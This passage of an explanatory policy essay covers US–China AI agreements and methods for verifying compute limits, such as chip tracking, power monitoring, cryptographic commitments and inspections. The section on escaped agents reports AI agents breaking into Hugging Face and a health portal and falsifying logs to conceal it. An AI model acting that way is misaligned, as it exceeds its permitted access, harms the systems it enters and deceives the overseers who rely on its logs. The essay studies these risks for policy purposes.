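|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Any published way to check it |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | A start date, a list of incidents, and rules on what to share |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Published results |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military uses of AI | A joint text, and a definition of "major" or "involvement" |

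The White House announcement, as described by the Greek technology site InfoCom, leaves gaps in the incident channel. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anybody would monitor it. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in the decisions, but may have less control over them than the two leaders intended.

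These agreements are modest because the governments disagree about larger ones. Beijing says it wants global rules, with the United Nations as the main forum, but its foreign ministry has rejected American proposals to slow AI development. The Trump administration has rejected global governance of AI, and in September Trump ruled out "putting on brakes". After Shenzhen he sounded more flexible, telling a reporter that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). But he added that he would not accept regulations that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

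None of the agreements forbids either side to steal from, break into or sabotage the other's AI companies. The agreements could still make an attack less likely by helping each government find out what had happened before it retaliated. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### Escaped agents as a shared problem

The incident channel concerns a danger that neither government wants. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise. They falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA cites this case and the OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian health portal as examples of incidents the channel might handle.

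RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise raised the possibility that Beijing would blame the American government if such an agent broke into a Chinese network. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent retaliation against the developer. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the warning would be more convincing if it came before China discovered the intrusion, or if it included technical evidence that Chinese experts could check.

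Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. He thinks each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the messages. The United States has part of this at the state level. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, which would be much too slow to stop an international crisis, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

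Other experts suggest different thresholds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and says both leaders should quickly be told about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

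Washington might have to share more through the channel than Beijing at first, because the best-known escapes have involved American models. American officials may not want to tell a rival which safeguards failed, since Chinese hackers could use the information before the developer fixed the problem. If an agent based on a Chinese company's open model caused damage instead, the company and Beijing might not know who was running it.

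### Company promises and scientific exchanges

Chinese developers have made many of the same safety promises as Western ones. In May 2024, Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits set in advance. Zhipu and the French developer Mistral both missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing their plans.

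That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to maintain safety teams. These promises could make an accident less likely, but they don't cover how companies treat competitors. Alibaba and DeepSeek now face accusations of copying Claude through false accounts.

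Cooperation on safety didn't protect Zhipu from American restrictions. Washington put Zhipu on its export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping China's military modernisation, eight months after the company signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The allegation could be true even if Zhipu was sincere about safety, but other Chinese companies might conclude that signing international commitments would do little for them.

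Scientists have found it easier to agree on specific dangers. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese researchers such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Western ones such as Yoshua Bengio. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face came close to crossing the last of these lines, and may have crossed it.

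Western developers have also taken part in private talks. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice in 2023 and discussed safety research and the risks of AI. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. Such meetings show that the two sides can work together on accidents, but they are weak evidence about the intentions of China's intelligence services, which don't need the scientists' consent to break into a laboratory. Beijing's limits on travel by AI researchers could also make the meetings harder to hold outside China.

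## How agreements could be verified, and whether that would reduce hostility

None of the AI agreements between Washington and Beijing has a published method for verifying compliance. Verification would be hard to add because inspections can endanger the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, which Katzke and Futerman summarise, gives this as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security. If no method can do both, states may prefer to pay for an arms race.

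### What an AI company would have to expose

The trade-off is worse for an AI company than for a missile base. A Soviet inspector counting American missiles couldn't take one, but somebody with full access to a developer's computers could copy its model weights. Weights can fill a terabyte or more, so a developer can protect them by strictly limiting how much data leaves the building. Training methods are harder to protect, because a valuable improvement might fit on one page and a visitor could remember it.

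A list of data centres would also show a rival which sites to attack. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But both countries also had armed submarines whose positions stayed secret, whereas a developer might keep nearly all its best chips at the listed sites. A government would sign the agreement, but the developer would bear much of the loss if an inspector turned out to be a spy.

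Katzke and Futerman also draw on an article by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about technologies with both civilian and military uses. Inspection works best when the two uses are easy to tell apart and the technology isn't yet spread through the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need exceptionally large data centres and nobody would depend on its product yet. This is doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence also train their most advanced models for sale, because the same data centre might produce both the next commercial model and the first dangerous one.

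### How large a hidden project would be

Most proposals concentrate on chips, because algorithms and data take up little space while a large training run needs a lot of hardware. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is plausible for an Nvidia H100, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is

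10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000.

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts. That is roughly the consumption of 30,000 American homes, so a foreign government would have a good chance of noticing it. But a cheater could make the project much less visible:

| How the cheater trains the model in 100 days | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
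|---|---|---|
| At one site | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Spread over ten sites | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| Ten sites, with an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computing | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| One site, adding 1% more training to an existing model | 290 | 0.4 MW |

These figures assume that spreading the work wastes no computing. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the waste will be small and that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that its proposals would work even in those conditions. Inspectors would therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which would include the sites with 2,900 chips but not a separate project with only 290.

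Better algorithms also weaken any fixed compute limit, because 10²⁶ operations will produce a more capable model each year. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given level of ability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others can build similar ones.

A limit on computing power could make theft more attractive, because a state that steals a finished model's weights doesn't need a training run. Inspectors would then have to check how states use models as well as how they make them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, covers only unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use, for example in military research, to future work.

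### Finding the chips

Inspectors could follow AI chips from the factory to their destruction, using serial numbers, cameras and visits to a random sample. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly moved 29,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the country moved only 2,900, inspectors would have to ask for about 1,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting it. So a fairly small number of visits could reveal a large diversion. But smuggled or secretly made chips would never be on the register, and inspectors would also have to trace the owners and locations of millions of existing older chips. Even a perfect count wouldn't show what anyone was doing with the chips.

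A state can monitor a rival by satellite without the rival's permission. Satellites can detect construction and, with infrared cameras, waste heat, but steelworks also produce heat, and a state could put a data centre underground or under water. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to other methods. They add that hiding a site takes more people. An underwater data centre, for example, might require help from one of the few companies that have built one, and the company's staff could reveal the project.

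### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to check whether the owner has accurately reported what the chips are used for, whether that use follows the rules and whether the chips are also doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that inspectors could use to check these things and to help find hidden chips. The layers are security features in the chips, network monitoring devices, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. A cheater will look for the weakest point, so excellent records from known data centres are of little use if nobody is looking for hidden ones.

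A chip with secure boot, a feature that lets it run only approved system software, could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This would give inspectors the most detailed view of the work, but they would have to trust a chip that the other side owns and may have designed. Researchers have repeatedly broken such features. In October 2025, academics published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD security systems and undermined Nvidia's, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre always has. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

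Separate devices avoid some of these problems because both sides can design and examine them. Network taps record a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers, which inspectors can compare with what the declared work should produce. Taps between servers miss what happens inside each server, and the most thorough kind would require manufacturers to redesign hardware around the chips. Inspectors can't use encrypted traffic without the key, but giving them the key could help a spy. Harack and colleagues think teams could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, partly because precise monitoring might require millions of devices.

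Inspectors could also repeat random parts of a declared training run on computers they trust. If the results don't roughly match, the declaration is probably false. Repeating the declared work can't reveal work that the company left out, so inspectors would also measure the chips' power use. If a company declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations but its power use suggests 10²⁶, a fifth of the computing is unaccounted for. These measurements are imprecise, however, and an error of only 3% across a million chips could hide the entire 29,000-chip run.

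Inspectors could also verify an agreement by visiting sites in person. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible but that physical access can often replace them. For example, inspectors could check a building for hidden rooms during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. They would find it much harder to tell what a program does by looking at the machines running it, and greater access would also give them more opportunity for theft.

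### Testing a model without revealing it

Cryptography might make the trade-off between transparency and security less severe. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. If anybody changes the file, the code no longer matches. Harack and colleagues propose combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard:

1. While a developer's computers work, they produce commitments to the data and code they are using. The other side receives only the commitments.
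2. Later, the developer sends the encrypted files to the neutral data centre.
3. The centre checks that they match the commitments, which proves that the developer hasn't substituted harmless files.
4. The centre runs the inspectors' tests on the files.
5. Only the results leave the centre.

The tests can be kept secret too. A test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. If the result is only "pass" or "fail", it reveals almost nothing else about the model.

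Simple tests may miss a clever violation, and human inspectors who investigate further might remember the secrets they see. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could eventually do this work, because an AI's memory can be erased afterwards. This would help protect methods short enough to fit on one page, provided that both governments trusted the auditor and its developer.

Part of this has worked in practice. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code and then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to each other. They used confidential computing, a hardware feature on recent Nvidia chips that keeps data secret while a program uses it. But all three organisations wanted the demonstration to succeed, whereas a system for verifying an agreement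 between the American and Chinese governments would have to withstand a determined attack by either one. Harack thinks existing systems are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to trust them against such an attack.

### Relying on people

A large project is hard to keep secret because many people know about it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built the data centres. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and give employees regular private meetings with inspectors. If everybody had to attend, an employee who reported something would not stand out. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions.

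These methods require little new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. But a state can weaken them by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. The team could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the research.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's consent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned about nuclear violations from them. But for an AI developer, this form of verification is itself an intrusion. A spy who enters its network to check compliance could also copy its weights or leave a way back in for sabotage. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's verification satellites. A similar promise to tolerate hackers would be much riskier because hackers, unlike satellites, can damage what they inspect.

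Agreed inspections could reduce this danger. MAIM relies on spying. Barnett and Scher note that it needs an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival states to see a project and sabotage it. If rival states could see enough through official inspections, a developer could lock out their spies without giving those states as much reason to fear the project. This may be the greatest benefit verification could offer a company.

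### What different agreements would change

The table compares four kinds of agreement. It assumes that each works as intended, which is far from certain.

| Agreement | What a rival could see | Hostility it might reduce | Reasons for hostility that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | What the other government chooses to report | Retaliation for an accident | Most reasons to steal or sabotage |
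| Computing limit | Chips, data centres and the size of training runs | Sabotage to stop a sudden leap | Existing models are still worth stealing |
| Joint project | The shared project from the inside | Theft from the project, or sabotage of it | Secret national projects and quarrels over control |
| Halt | Whether anyone is training a frontier model | Sabotage out of fear of superintelligence | A cheater could gain more than before |

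The incident channel that Washington and Beijing have agreed to create would be the easiest measure to operate because it requires no inspectors. It would also provide the least proof, since a government that reports nothing might have had no incidents or might be hiding one. Cryptographic commitments could make messages sent through the channel more convincing. If an American developer had made such commitments to its computer logs before an AI agent escaped, it could later show Chinese experts that it had not rewritten the logs, though not that they were complete.

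A computing limit addresses the fear behind preventive sabotage more directly. If Chinese inspectors could see that no American company was training a model far beyond the limit, Beijing would have less reason to disable a data centre as a precaution. The commitment problem would remain, because inspectors could not know whether companies would comply in future, but they might provide a warning. If they discovered an illegal 100-day training run on its twentieth day, their government would have 80 days to object, start its own project or plan an attack. Without inspections, it might learn of the model only after the company had finished it.

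However, chips are only a rough guide to what an AI can do, so two countries could keep to the same computing limit and still disagree about who was ahead. A limit could also preserve the lead of whoever had the best models when it began, so the other side might refuse to sign, or sign and then try to steal those models.

A joint project would remove its members' reason to steal from it, because they would already have access, and a member that sabotaged it would damage its own investment. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, since the shared institution would keep its members informed. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which put industries essential to war under common control after the Second World War, as an example of such an arrangement in a sensitive area. But if states agreed to build the most dangerous AI only in the joint project,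 they would also have to verify that nobody was building it elsewhere, which is as hard as checking compliance with a limit on computing power. A member could also learn the project's methods and then leave. Western developers might have to hand over staff and models to an institution that included their main rival.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt to frontier AI development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which could take decades. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high if states rely on threats of sabotage, though both work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt.

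A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 shows how strict a halt might have to be. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed in the earlier example, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the low threshold leaves some margin for algorithms that need less computation. But it would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection. The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors can't detect new ideas by counting chips, so they would have to rely much more on informants and interviews.

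A chip agreement would do little to stop Chinese companies from copying Claude's answers, the most common hostile act on record. These companies want better products, and would still want them if both governments kept to a computing limit. A separate rule could forbid training on another company's outputs, and inspectors could search declared training data for such outputs. But Baker and colleagues expect their methods to verify rules about most of a large model's training data, rather than every example. The roughly 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 would be a tiny part of such data, so a company might be able to hide a similar number copied from a competitor.

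### When an alarm is false

Inspections could also create hostility by raising false alarms. Suppose that 10% of the parties to an agreement cheat in a given year, and that three independent detection methods each catch half of the cheaters and wrongly accuse 10% of the honest parties.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Cheaters caught | Honest parties accused | Chance that an accused party has cheated |
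|---|---|---|---|
| Any one method | 87.5% | 27% | 26% |
| At least two methods | 50% | 3% | 66% |

In an invented example, making accusations after one suspicious result catches most cheaters, but nearly three-quarters of the accused are innocent. Requiring two verification methods to agree makes an accusation much more reliable but misses half of the cheaters. Any agreement would face the same choice. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might want to act on the first sign, which would be dangerous if its response was an attack.

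Baker and colleagues recommend starting with smaller steps. Before imposing penalties, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate more closely and demand that the owner temporarily switch off some chips. This gives an honest party time to clear its name, but a cheater could use that time to finish the violation. Inspectors would also have to work out whether a company had cheated alone or with its government's help. One proposal is to make governments report violations on their territory, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity.

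### The case against relying on verification

Much of this technology doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not currently verify rules on what data centres compute. They think this would be possible after five years of serious effort, but frontier AI could change a great deal in that time. But they expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited. If they are right, the understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen will be hard to verify.

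Funding for verification research has also been small. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 funders gave $4.1 million for research on a leading proposal for monitoring devices, enough to buy about 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Supporters reply that governments could begin with inspectors, interviews and existing chip features while engineers develop better tools. This is reasonable, but inspectors with broad access also pose the greatest risk to a company's secrets, so companies might be most reluctant to accept the methods that are available now.

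Cheating is a bigger problem for some agreements than others. An agreement that requires perfect compliance would probably fail, because a small team can hide a few hundred chips. Imperfect checks may be enough in a trust dilemma, where neither government wants to race alone. But if a government thinks racing alone would bring it dominance, even a small chance of escaping detection could tempt it to cheat. The value of imperfect inspections therefore depends on what the governments believe about the race, which inspections can't verify.

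Advocates such as amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argue that verification technology could let both countries control the pace of AI without naively trusting each other. This would work only if both wanted to do so. Katzke and Futerman consider a lack of political will a bigger barrier than technology, and Harack and colleagues admit that their plans depend on political will. Neither government currently supports a slowdown.

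Baker and colleagues reply that a crisis could change governments' minds, as the Cuban missile crisis did for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and the United States had been negotiating over a nuclear test ban since 1958 without reaching a treaty, but less than a year after the crisis they agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. They exempted underground tests largely because they couldn't agree on inspections.
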